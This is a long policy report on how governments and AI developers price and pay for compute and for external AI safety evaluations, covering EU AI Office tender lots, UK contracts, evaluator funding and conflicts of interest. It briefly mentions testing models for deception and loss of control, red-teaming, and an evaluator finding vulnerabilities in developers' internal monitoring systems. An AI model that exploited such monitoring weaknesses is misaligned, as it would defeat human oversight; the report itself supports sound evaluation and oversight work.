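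Actual Indian prices could fall a good deal before this becomes a problem. *Transparent, Scalable Pricing for your AI Workloads*, from Yotta's Shakti Cloud service, listed a B200 in mid-2025 at ₹527 an hour on demand and ₹307 with a three-year commitment. A 30% cut would bring the on-demand price to ₹369, still above the official ₹291. For now the greater danger is that costs rise. Quarterly bids can only lower the official price, so providers would have to absorb the increase or stop adding chips.

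In Canada, the firm has to ask for the lower price itself. It keeps $20,000 of the $60,000 saving if the supplier is Canadian and $30,000 if the supplier is foreign, so it has some reason to bargain, but less than a firm that pays its whole bill. If its agreement allows, it could instead leave the bill at $200,000 and use the lower price to run 43% more hours, and the government would save nothing.

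Two other rules strongly affect a firm's incentive to negotiate a lower price. Federal, provincial and municipal governments may together cover up to 100% of eligible costs, and a firm with a full subsidy has no financial reason to negotiate. But ISED offers some firms, usually those whose projects seem to benefit Canada less, a contribution they must repay. These firms eventually pay the whole bill, so they keep nearly all of any saving.

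### What each government learns about costs

India publishes a price for every chip, which helps anyone negotiating elsewhere. India learns much less from the bids about what the chips cost to run. If providers bid 10% below the last published price, those bids mostly reflect earlier bids.

MeitY's comparisons with the market are also unreliable. In January 2025 it listed a 65% discount on one H100 and an 88% discount on a machine with eight, although the winning bid was ₹170 per chip in both cases. The discounts differ because MeitY used a market price of ₹480 for the single chip and ₹1,401 per chip for the larger machine.

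ISED sees invoices, so it can find out what firms pay after private discounts. If it recorded the chip type and hours on each invoice, the data would be useful to a government planning to buy compute. But customers who pay only a third of the bill may accept higher prices than others would, and invoices don't show the supplier's costs. EuroHPC's audited running costs are better evidence of those costs, but they cover only public machines.

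## The EU AI Office's contracts for AI safety evaluation

The EU AI Office's tender for AI safety evaluation is worth €9.08 million and covers several years. Contractors are to test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour. The Office had to budget for this work even though two evaluations of the same model can have very different costs, whereas an hour on an H100 is much the same product anywhere.

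### What one evaluation costs

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a public comparison of AI agents. Their 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. The *AutoformBench* runs cost an average of $41 each, about 22 times as much.

Much of that gap arises because an agent works in steps, and at each step the model normally reads the whole record of the run so far. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 420,000 tokens over 20 steps and 10.1 million over 100 steps, about 24 times as many. At $3 per million tokens, the short run costs $1.26 and the long one $30.30. Many developers charge only about a tenth of the normal price for text the model has just read, which would cut the cost of the long run to about $3.60, but only if the evaluator's software uses the discount.

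Users of many current models can choose how long the model reasons before it answers, and they pay for the reasoning tokens. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. So an evaluator who wants to see a model's best performance has to try several settings, and trying three settings with each of two scaffolds takes six full tests.

Showing that a model can't do something takes many runs. If a model fails all of n independent attempts at a task, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model's true success rate is below about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. For one model on one task in one setting, 300 attempts cost about $550 at the leaderboard's average price and about $12,300 at the *AutoformBench* average.

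Someone also has to read the agent's transcripts. *TasteVal* assumes an expert costs $119 an hour, which is about €103 at $1.15 to the euro, or roughly €830 a day. Spending ten minutes on each of 3,000 transcripts would take 500 hours and cost about €52,000. Most evaluators would read a sample, or have another model read the rest.

Human trials can cost even more. An uplift study compares the success rates of two groups, one attempting a task with the help of an AI model and the other without it. The smaller the difference the study has to detect, the more participants it needs and the more it costs. If 20% of people succeed without the model, a study needs about 36 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%, and about 135 in each to detect a rise to 35%. If each participant works for 20 hours at €40 an hour, participants' pay alone comes to about €58,000 for the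 first study and €216,000 for the second. Laboratory work would add a good deal to that.

### The six lots

The tender's legal basis is the AI Act, which gives the AI Office the power to monitor and evaluate general-purpose models. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported the opening of the tender on 2 May 2025, and bids were due on 25 August, according to Werner's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The Digital Europe programme funds the tender. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total as €9,080,000, and SamuelK's *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025) breaks it down by lot. The last column of the table assumes every lot lasts three years, as lot 1 does.

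| Lot | Subject | Budget | Budget per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.80m | €0.60m |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2.00m | €0.67m |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.80m | €0.60m |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.20m | €0.40m |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.20m | €0.40m |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08m | €0.36m |

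FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the consortium that won lot 1. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which specialises in risk modelling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on lot 4, where it will do red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

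The policy consultancy Technopolis Group won the work on sociotechnical risks, which matches lot 5. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists the firm's collaborators as TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028.

Specialists won lot 1, and a consultancy with specialist partners won the sociotechnical work. These awards only partly support an earlier complaint by SamuelK, who works for a company that helps firms bid for EU contracts. SamuelK had said that AI tenders usually went to standard consultants who knew the paperwork but not the subject.

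These are small budgets for three years. The six organisations in Lot 1 get an average of €100,000 each per year. One full-time employee would cost more than that, based on the €86,000 salary in the earlier grant example plus 25% for overhead. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024 alone, over three-quarters of the budget for all six lots.

Suppose the lot 1 consortium spent a tenth of its budget, or €60,000 a year, on tokens. That would pay for about 37,500 runs at the leaderboard's average price per run, or about 1,700 at the *AutoformBench* average. With 300 attempts per task, 1,700 runs would cover five or six tasks for one model. The AI Office will probably want to test several models a year.

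### Pricing the different tasks

The European Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, lists much the same tasks for each of the first five lots, though their scope varies. The table matches each task to a form of payment that would suit its costs.

| Task | Main costs | Payment that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops to model risks and set thresholds | Expert days, easy to forecast | Fixed price per workshop |
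| New tests, private to the Commission | Expert days, hard to forecast | Price per stage, with a trial run before final payment |
| Adding existing public tests | Software work | Price per test |
| Standard procedure and report template | Staff days | Fixed price |
| Red-teaming and uplift studies on demand | Expert days, tokens, participants | Day rates, with tokens and participants at cost |
| Regular briefings on new developments | Staff days | Price per briefing |
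| Lot 6 software | Programmers | Fixed price per release |
| Lot 6 cloud support | Machine hours | At cost, up to a limit |

Workshops are the easiest to price. If 15 experts attend for two days and the organisers need 35 days to prepare and write up the results, the job takes 65 person-days and costs about €54,000 at €830 a day. Neither side has much reason to expect the cost to differ from the estimate. The contractor could still save money by inviting cheaper experts, so the contract should specify who attends.

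New private tests are harder to price because nobody can tell how good a test is until strong models have tried it. Privacy also raises the price. If a test costs €300,000 to build, a firm that can sell it to three governments needs only €100,000 from each to break even, but one that builds it for the Commission alone needs the full €300,000, a sixth of the lot 1 budget.

In lot 1, SecureBio (2026) will both adapt existing tests for the Commission, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones to fill gaps. It already had a contract for biological evaluations with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Supplying an existing test to the Commission adds only the cost of fitting it into the Commission's system. Under cost reimbursement, the Commission would pay only for that work, while a fixed price would let SecureBio recover part of what it spent on the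 original test. Some recovery seems fair, since otherwise the first buyer pays the full cost of developing a test that later buyers also use.

Private tests also become less reliable with use. To test a model on the developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the questions there, so the developer could in principle store them. If a contract pays once for a private test and doesn't provide for replacing it, the Commission's results will become less reliable each year.

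Red-teaming has no natural end, because a team can always try another attack. Paying for each flaw found would encourage teams to look for easy flaws, and a team that failed to break a robust model would earn nothing, even though that result is also useful. Day rates avoid these problems but reward teams for taking longer. The best compromise is probably a day rate with a maximum number of days for each order, which also fits the theory from the first section that cost reimbursement suits complex work. Uplift studies are a bit easier to price, because the Commission can order a set number of participants.

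Briefings suit a unit price because their frequency is easy to specify. A contractor would save money by reusing material it already writes for other clients, which doesn't harm the Commission as long as the material covers the right models and incidents.

Lot 6 covers software, cloud support and a method for testing agents across all the risks, and teams from the other five lots may run their tests on its platform. If the lot 6 contractor pays for the machines out of a fixed sum, those teams have no reason to limit their use, and the contractor has an incentive to ration it. The Commission could avoid this by paying for the cloud account itself and giving each lot an allowance.

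### How the Commission pays for such work

The notice describes the tasks but gives no payment terms, and it doesn't make clear who pays for model usage. The best guide to the Commission's habits is a tender from the same department for two public chatbots, one of which explains the AI Act to small firms. The European Commission's *Call for tenders EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095* sets out these terms:

- Bidders quote one total price that covers every requirement, and the price counts for 40% of the score.
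- The Commission pays when it approves three reports, due in months 5, 12 and 18.
- It has 30 days to approve or reject each report, and silence counts as approval.
- Bidders quote in euros and bear any change in exchange rates.

That is a fixed price paid in stages. If the evaluation contracts work the same way, several of these terms would matter a lot.

Approving a report does little to verify how many runs an evaluator did, so approval should depend on logs of every run, which the evaluator already has.

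The exchange-rate rule matters because the developers of the leading models charge mostly in dollars. If the euro falls by 10% against the dollar, a token bill priced in dollars rises by 11% in euros.

The weight on price also gives bidders a reason to promise fewer runs, which is the easiest way to cut a bid's price unless the tender fixes the number. The chatbot tender uses the same price formula as the gigafactory tender, so a bid that costs 25% more than the cheapest gets 32 of the 40 points for price. To make up the lost 8 points, it needs to score about 13 points higher out of 100 on quality.

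A single total price also suits on-demand services poorly, because the bidder can't know how many red-teaming exercises the AI Office will order. The bidder has to guess, or the contract has to set a maximum. The chatbot tender has a useful clause that lets the Commission buy similar services from the same contractor within three years of signing, for up to half of the original value, without a new competition. A clause like that for lot 1 would allow up to €900,000 in additional purchases.

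### When the cost of model usage triples

Bidders for the AI Office's contracts had to write their budgets by August 2025 for work that lasts into 2028. They could not have known what the leading models would cost to run by then. The price per token may rise, or the models may use more tokens because they work for longer. Without the discount for re-read text, a run with 73% more steps costs three times as much.

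Suppose the AI Office orders a test of a new model, with ten tasks and 300 attempts at each. The evaluator expects each attempt to cost about €33 in tokens, or €100,000 in all. Staff and other costs are €450,000, and the evaluator adds €50,000 of profit, so the fixed price is €600,000. Then the tokens turn out to cost €100 per attempt. The table shows what happens under different contracts.

| Contract | Commission pays | Evaluator's profit | Attempts |
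|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, full plan | €600,000 | −€150,000 | 3,000 |
| Fixed price, attempts cut to fit the token budget | €600,000 | €50,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrun on tokens shared equally | €700,000 | −€50,000 | 3,000 |
| Tokens billed at cost | €800,000 | €50,000 | 3,000 |
| New price of €100 per attempt, half the plan | €650,000 | €50,000 | 1,500 |
| Free access to the model | €500,000 | €50,000 | 3,000 |

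The second row shows the dangerous case. If a model fails every attempt, an evaluator that runs 100 attempts per task instead of 300 can only show that the success rate is below 3%, rather than the planned 1%. In both cases, the evaluator could truthfully report that "the model did not succeed at any task". A small nonprofit may have little choice but to run fewer attempts, since a loss of €150,000 could force it to lose two members of staff.

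A careful bidder could raise its price to cover the risk that token costs rise. If it sees a one-in-four chance that they triple, its expected token bill is €150,000 and it should bid €650,000. Under the chatbot tender's scoring, the extra €50,000 would lose it about 3 points against a rival that ignores the risk, so the likely winner is the bidder that has underestimated the cost. Token prices can also fall, and a fall of two-thirds would give the evaluator a windfall of about €67,000.

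If the Commission reimburses tokens at cost, the evaluator neither loses nor makes money on them. But if the fee for staff is fixed, the evaluator has an incentive to replace staff work with tokens, just as the hospitals had an incentive to replace labour with capital after 1983. The Commission can limit this by capping the token bill and requiring experts to read a minimum number of transcripts. The contract also needs to state what happens if the evaluator reaches the cap.

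A price per run helps only if the parties set it after they know which model they are testing. If they fix it at €33 in advance and a run costs €100, the evaluator loses €67 each time and will do as few runs as it can. If the evaluator quotes a new price for each model, the Commission can decide whether doing 3,000 runs instead of 1,500 is worth an extra €150,000. The Commission should make that decision because it knows what the evidence is for. The contract also has to define a run, including how many tokens the agent may use.

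Free access is the remedy that costs the public least, and it probably costs the developer much less than the list price of the tokens. The Commission is in a strong position to ask for it because Article 92 of the AI Act lets it request access to a model for an evaluation, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models also commits signatories to give some outside evaluators free access after a model's release.

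The drawback is that the developer then controls the tap. It can limit how many requests the evaluator sends per minute, and it knows which account belongs to the evaluator, so it could treat that account differently. A sensible contract would use free access for most runs and pay for a small share through an ordinary customer account, to check that the results match. (Evaluators whose whole fee comes from the developer have a larger problem with independence.)

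### Fees for the scientific panel

The AI Act gives regulators a second source of expertise, a scientific panel of independent experts created by Article 68. The panel advises the AI Office and can alert it to risks from general-purpose models. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454 set up the panel in March 2025, with up to 60 members. Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out evaluations.

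National authorities can call on the same experts to help them enforce the Act. Governments may have to pay for this help under Article 69, which separates fees from recoverable costs and leaves the level and structure of both to the implementing regulation. The split resembles a contract that pays for the expert's time and reimburses expenses such as travel.

Suppose an authority wants 20 days of expert help with a complicated model. At €700 a day plus €3,000 for travel, it pays €17,000. That daily fee is less than the €830 implied by *TasteVal*, so experts with good alternatives would earn less by taking part. At €1,200 a day, the bill is €27,000, and some authorities would go without the help.

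Article 69 requires the fees to take account of cost-effectiveness and of effective access for every member state, two aims that conflict. The Future of Life Institute newsletter quotes Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, as saying that "most member states are almost broke" and are losing technical staff to companies that pay better. The authorities with the fewest in-house experts would therefore struggle most to pay for the panel's help. But if the help were free, every authority would have a reason to send the panel work that its own staff could do, and the 60 part-time experts would soon run out of time.

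A free allowance would handle both problems fairly well. If each of the 27 countries got 15 free days a year, the total would be 405 days, or about 7 per expert on a full panel. Countries would pay the full fee for any further days. Small countries would get the same allowance as large ones. This gives them more days per inhabitant, but it is sensible because a model is equally hard to understand whatever the size of the country.

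### Contracts of the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does much of its testing with its own staff and buys additional work from outside suppliers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose notices give the value of each contract.

| Supplier | Work | Value | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and tests on cyber and autonomous abilities | £5,000,000 | 18 bids |
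| Smarter Society | Administering a fund for outside evaluations | £2,300,000 | Not stated |
| Mila | Recruiting and paying experts for the International AI Safety Report | £720,000 | None |
| SaferAI | Review of AISI's methods for assessing risk | £63,542.92 | None |

The Rethink Priorities contract is worth more than half of the EU's entire tender. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) shows that DSIT first estimated the value at £2.5 million and then signed for twice that. The notice includes no reason for the increase. The scope may have grown, or the estimate may have been too low. The second explanation would illustrate how hard it is to set a price in advance.

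Price counted for 20% of the score in that competition, quality for 70% and social value for 10%. If DSIT scored prices as the Commission did for its chatbots, a bid 25% above the cheapest would lose 4 points overall. It could make them up with about 6 more quality points before weighting, compared with 13 under the Commission's weights. A bidder therefore had less reason to plan a thin evaluation to lower its price. Thirteen of the 18 bids came from small and medium-sized firms, so plenty of organisations are willing to do such work, even if far fewer can do it well.

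The smaller contracts suggest that specialised tasks have far fewer suppliers. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) records that DSIT hired SaferAI without a competition because, for technical reasons, no other organisation could do the job. SaferAI is also a partner in the EU's lot 1, and SecureBio works for both the EU and the US. A government that wants to compare prices for a biological evaluation will often find that the only other quotes come from the same few organisations, or that there are none. It could learn more by finding out what other governments paid, which is easier if they publish it.

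AISI wanted many new tests quickly, so DSIT hired Smarter Society to run an evaluation fund instead of signing a contract with each evaluator itself. Bids closed on 9 October 2024, DSIT awarded the contract on 21 October, and the contract ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the government's financial year (DSIT, 2025). Spending £2.3 million in that time means about £100,000 a week. Such a short period favours evaluators that already have a test to sell, because a new one might take longer to write and try out.

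An intermediary like this can pay small suppliers per test without a full public procurement for each one. It also adds a layer of overhead, and the published value doesn't separate Smarter Society's fee from the money it passed on to evaluators. If the fee were 10%, the evaluators would have received about £2.07 million.

The contract with Mila, a Canadian research institute, pays a fixed sum but works much like plain cost reimbursement. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), an April 2025 notice, explains that AISI needed an organisation to find, employ and pay the specialists who write the report. The award notice, also titled *International Resource* (2025), sets the value at £720,000 for about ten months. Most of that is almost certainly the specialists' pay. A fixed sum gives Mila a reason to hire fewer or cheaper writers, but Mila had already worked on the previous two editions, and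 its reputation would suffer if the report got worse.

AISI also gives grants through its Challenge Fund, which opened in 2025 with £5 million and offers up to £200,000 for each research project on AI safety and security. AISI can specify the test it wants in a contract and refuse to pay for a bad one, but grant recipients choose their own research questions, and AISI's main control is deciding whether to fund the project. Grants suit research into new ways of testing, where AISI couldn't write the specification anyway, but they are a poor way to get a particular model tested by a particular date.

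## Evaluators paid by the AI developers they test

Governments pay for only part of the outside testing of AI models. Developers also bring in evaluators, often before releasing a model. Philanthropists and the developers provide most of the money for this work, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for regular independent audits of the leading AI companies. Developers also compensate evaluators by letting them use their models for free.

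### Fees, free usage and donations

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors with money, credits for using its models, or both. It adds that some assessors decline payment and that no payment depends on the results.

Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, charges for its work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks for fair market value because it wants evaluation to become a normal industry in which evaluators earn a fair price. Apollo refuses any job whose pay depends on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer do not take part in evaluating that developer.

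The ban on investments matters more now because Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a type of company that can have shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. Its earlier funding included a philanthropic grant of $2,178,700, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*.

METR takes no fees from AI developers. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the EU AI Office, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from the developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once described a policy that allowed donations from AI company employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of the leading AI companies.

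Epoch AI, which publishes research and also builds and runs tests, is funded by both grants and paid work for AI developers. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from one grantmaker in October 2026, alongside paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising its clients. It wants full editorial control of what it publishes, but it also invests part of its funds in AI and chip stocks.

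| | Fees from developers | Other income | Limits on developers' influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Donations, small EU contract | No donations from employees of leading AI companies |
| Apollo Research | Market rate | Philanthropic grants in the past | No other grants or investments from those it evaluates |
| Epoch AI | At least consultants' prices | Mostly grants | Editorial control of publications |

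Donations can pay for a lot of evaluation, though few evaluators are likely to raise as much as METR. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, nearly nine times what METR spent in 2024.

### What free usage is worth

Free usage is a payment, since the evaluator would otherwise have to buy it, but its value depends heavily on how it is calculated. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's price for that model was $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes. Suppose an evaluator does 3,000 of the 100-step runs from the previous section, and the model writes half of the tokens that each step adds. Each run costs $53 at those prices, or about $8.45 with the discount for re-read text. The free usage is therefore worth about $159,000 without the discount and about $25,000 with it.

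Developers don't usually publish what a token costs them to produce. The table assumes that the developer's full cost is half of the discounted price and that electricity is a tenth of that cost, as in the server model from the first section.

| Basis for valuing the 3,000 runs | Value |
|---|---|
| List price without the discount | $159,000 |
| List price with the discount | $25,000 |
| Developer's full cost | $13,000 |
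| Electricity, if the chips would otherwise be idle | $1,300 |

The evaluator saves the $25,000 it would have paid as a careful customer. On these assumptions, the access could cost the developer between $1,300 and $25,000. The cost would reach $25,000 if paying customers were waiting for the same chips, because the developer would lose that much in sales. Readers therefore learn little about the size of the payment from a disclosure that mentions only "free access."

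Tokens may be the smaller part of what the developer provides. OpenAI has given evaluators early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, access to a model's raw reasoning. Ordinary customers can't buy these, so they have no list price. Outside testing also takes the developer's staff time. According to the LessWrong post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Anthropic said that working with METR required significant science and engineering support on its side.

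METR uses its free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If 40 staff each used $25,000 of tokens a year, replacing the free tokens would cost METR $1 million a year, which it could now afford. Donors can also help with these costs, and one gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing in July 2026, but they can't buy access to a model that a developer hasn't released.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts a philanthropic grant as a resource that the evaluator controls, because the funder can't simply withdraw it during the funded period, but counts a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. Among the 12 African evaluation projects it studied, teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from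 the paper's definition of independence, which includes being able to continue testing without putting that access at risk.

### How a fixed fee still leaves a reason to please

Paying an evaluator the same fee for a job whatever the findings removes the most obvious temptation to write a favorable report. But the developer still makes several decisions that affect the evaluator.

When a developer chooses its own evaluator, the choice can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, and three evaluators differ only in how many attempts they make. The evaluator that makes the fewest attempts is the least likely to see a success, so a developer that hires it is more likely to get a favorable result.

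| Attempts per task | Chance of seeing at least one success |
|---|---|
| 300 | 95% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 30 | 26% |

A developer that hires the evaluator that makes 30 attempts will probably get a reassuring report, and probably a cheaper one, even though none of the evaluators has changed its methods to please anyone. The developer also influences when the evaluator can start, which versions of the model it can test and which questions it works on.

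After the report, the developer decides whether to hire the evaluator again. Suppose that every year a developer orders the €600,000 evaluation from the previous section, which earned a profit of €50,000. If each renewal has a 90% chance, the evaluator can expect about 3.7 more contracts over the next five years. If a harsh report lowers the chance of the next renewal to 60%, the expected number falls to about 2.5. The harsh report then costs the evaluator about €740,000 in expected income, even though the fee for the current job stays the same. An evaluator that can move its staff straight to other clients loses only the profit on those contracts, about €61,000, but a small evaluator with specialised staff probably can't move them that quickly.

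Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that this dependence on repeat business gives third parties a reason to produce favourable assessments. Brundage and colleagues add that the bias can be unconscious. For example, an evaluator might decide that an ambiguous result isn't worth another week of testing.

Financial auditors limit this problem by not depending too much on one client. Typical thresholds are 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator with equally large clients would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. There may not be that many developers of leading models willing to hire the same evaluator, so Brundage and colleagues think the threshold might have to be higher for AI.

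An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the developer for access. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before METR published it. Both sides understood informally that the review was about confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

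The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require an assessor to get written approval before publishing its work. They also classify what the assessor produces, the outputs of unreleased models, and the terms of the agreement as confidential. One excerpt lets researchers publish results from publicly released versions. That exception is useful, but it applies only after the release, when a warning can no longer affect the decision to launch.

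### Reputation, published terms and the need for access

The usual defence of this arrangement is reputation. An evaluator sells credibility, so a report that turned out to be a whitewash would damage its business with everyone else. This works best when mistakes come to light quickly, and a missed dangerous ability may not. It also depends on who the customers are. METR's donors pay for reports they can believe, whereas some developers might be content with a report that looks good enough at launch. (Donors can have preferences too, and one who gives money out of fear of AI might prefer an alarming result.)

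Some evidence suggests that developers tolerate criticism. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic still let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. In October, METR reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring too. But these are relationships that lasted, and an evaluator that a developer quietly stopped working with would not appear among them.

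Published terms help readers judge how much to trust a report. If METR had not explained OpenAI's right of approval, few readers would have known about it. The AI Evaluator Forum, which includes METR and several other evaluators, has written a standard called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard rules out pay that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. Disclosure doesn't change the incentives, though. A reader who learns that a developer provides 40% of an evaluator's income still has to guess how that affected the report.

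The practical argument for working with developers is that nobody can test an unreleased model without their help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and run. METR also thinks developers should be able to share technical details in confidence, and that it is useful to test how outside evaluation works in practice before adding formal oversight. These are good reasons to cooperate now, but none of them requires giving the developer the final say over the report.

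The conflict of interest matters when the evaluator is supposed to check the company's claims for somebody else. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes some outside assessors as extra expertise or capacity for a company's own safety team. The company should choose and pay those assessors, as it would any contractor.

### Other ways to collect the money

Thurnherr and colleagues note that developers gain the most from advanced AI, so one can argue that they should pay most of the cost of evaluations. But a developer can pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues list several ways to separate payment from that choice, and recommend research into them instead of a particular one because there is little evidence on how well they work. They don't say who would set the price or check the cost, so the answers in the table are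 inferences from how each kind of payer usually buys things.

| Payer | Who would set the price | Who would check the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | The insurer and the evaluator, by negotiation | The insurer, in private |
| Pool run by a regulator | The regulator, by tender or with a fixed tariff | The regulator, then public auditors |
| Business users | Each customer, or a group that buys together | Probably nobody, apart from comparing quotes |
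| Industry levy | The body that runs the levy | That body and its accountants |

Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they want accurate reports. But they care only about the part of the damage they have insured. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of damage, and its policy pays at most $500 million. The insurer expects to lose $5 million a year, so it would pay at most that much each year for tests that removed the risk. The same tests would be worth up to $100 million a year to society as a whole. The developer can also move to an insurer that asks for fewer tests. And insurers may not want the business at all, since some have asked about excluding AI risks from their policies.

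Developers pay into a regulator's pool, and the regulator hires the evaluators. This helps only if the regulator also assigns evaluators to developers. If developers still picked their own evaluator and sent the bill to the pool, the evaluator would have the same reason to please them as before. If the regulator assigns evaluators, they depend on the regulator instead, which might prefer quiet reports in some years and dramatic ones in others. The regulator also has to choose between reimbursing costs and setting a tariff, both of which have problems. The next section describes a randomised test of a similar arrangement with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

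Business users, such as hospitals and banks, bear some of the harm when a model fails, so they have a reason to want honest tests, but each would like the others to pay. If a test costs $600,000 and would be worth $10,000 to each of 200 hospitals, it is worth $2 million in total, but no single hospital would buy it. A $3,000 surcharge on each hospital's subscription would cover the cost. If the developer collected the surcharge, however, it might end up choosing the evaluator again.

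A levy on developers could be very small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of the most advanced models. If 300 people cost $250,000 each per year, the total would be $75 million. Developers with combined annual sales of $50 billion could cover that with a 0.15% levy. An industry body that ran the levy would answer to the developers as a group, and they might all prefer cheap, lenient evaluators. But no single developer could drop an evaluator after a bad report, which would be an improvement. An independent administrator would be better, but someone would still have to monitor its spending.

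### Certification bodies in the EU

The EU already relies on assessors paid by the firms they assess. Makers of many medical devices, for example, need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved for the purpose. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees. The AI Act takes the same approach to some high-risk AI systems, but not to general-purpose models.

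EU law allows clients to pay for assessments but tries to protect the assessors' independence. Decision 768/2008/EC, the template for EU product laws, forbids assessment bodies from linking the pay of their top managers or assessors to the number of assessments they carry out or to the results. The rule about numbers matters because an assessor who gets a bonus for each finished file has a reason to approve files quickly. The 2017 Medical Devices Regulation also bans pay that depends on results. The AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and its competitors, and bans consultancy work that would compromise their judgement.

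These rules cover the assessors' pay but not their employer's income. Suppose a notified body earns €10 million a year, €300,000 of it from one manufacturer. An assessor who refuses that manufacturer a certificate keeps the same salary, and the body risks losing 3% of its income. At an evaluator with four clients that pay equal amounts, the same refusal risks 25% of its income, and the assessor may reasonably wonder whether their job will last another year. A ban on results-based pay therefore protects staff better in a large market than in a small one.

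The medical device rules also make it harder to shop around for a lenient notified body. A manufacturer can't apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused. Notified bodies must publish their standard fees, so customers and governments can compare prices. AI evaluators could adopt both ideas without a new source of money. If a developer had to report every evaluator it had engaged for a model, including any it dropped halfway, readers could at least see when it had replaced a strict one.

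### Who pays under the rules and proposals of 2026

The rules in force in 2026 mostly leave developers to pay for external evaluations, without explicitly addressing payment. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to get independent external evaluations, at least when they can find qualified evaluators, but sets no fee. A developer could fail to find one because it offered too little, so regulators should ask what it offered before accepting that none was available. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't specify who pays them or require developers to hire any.

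Brundage and colleagues go further, suggesting that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, which would make the audit part of the cost of selling to the state. They also propose a public oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one the US created for company auditors after the Enron scandal. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to developers paying their auditors, before the industry grew used to choosing its own.

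Under METR's proposal for assessing the risk of losing control of AI, METR's donors, rather than the developers, pay the staff, because METR doesn't accept compensation for such assessments. Developers provide the access and tokens. This could start without a new law, but a developer can refuse or withdraw at any time.

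## The Gujarat experiment on how auditors are paid

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, much as AI developers choose many of their evaluators. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers changed those rules for about half of 473 factories, picked at random, and had independent teams check the results.

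### Audits that cost less than the measurements

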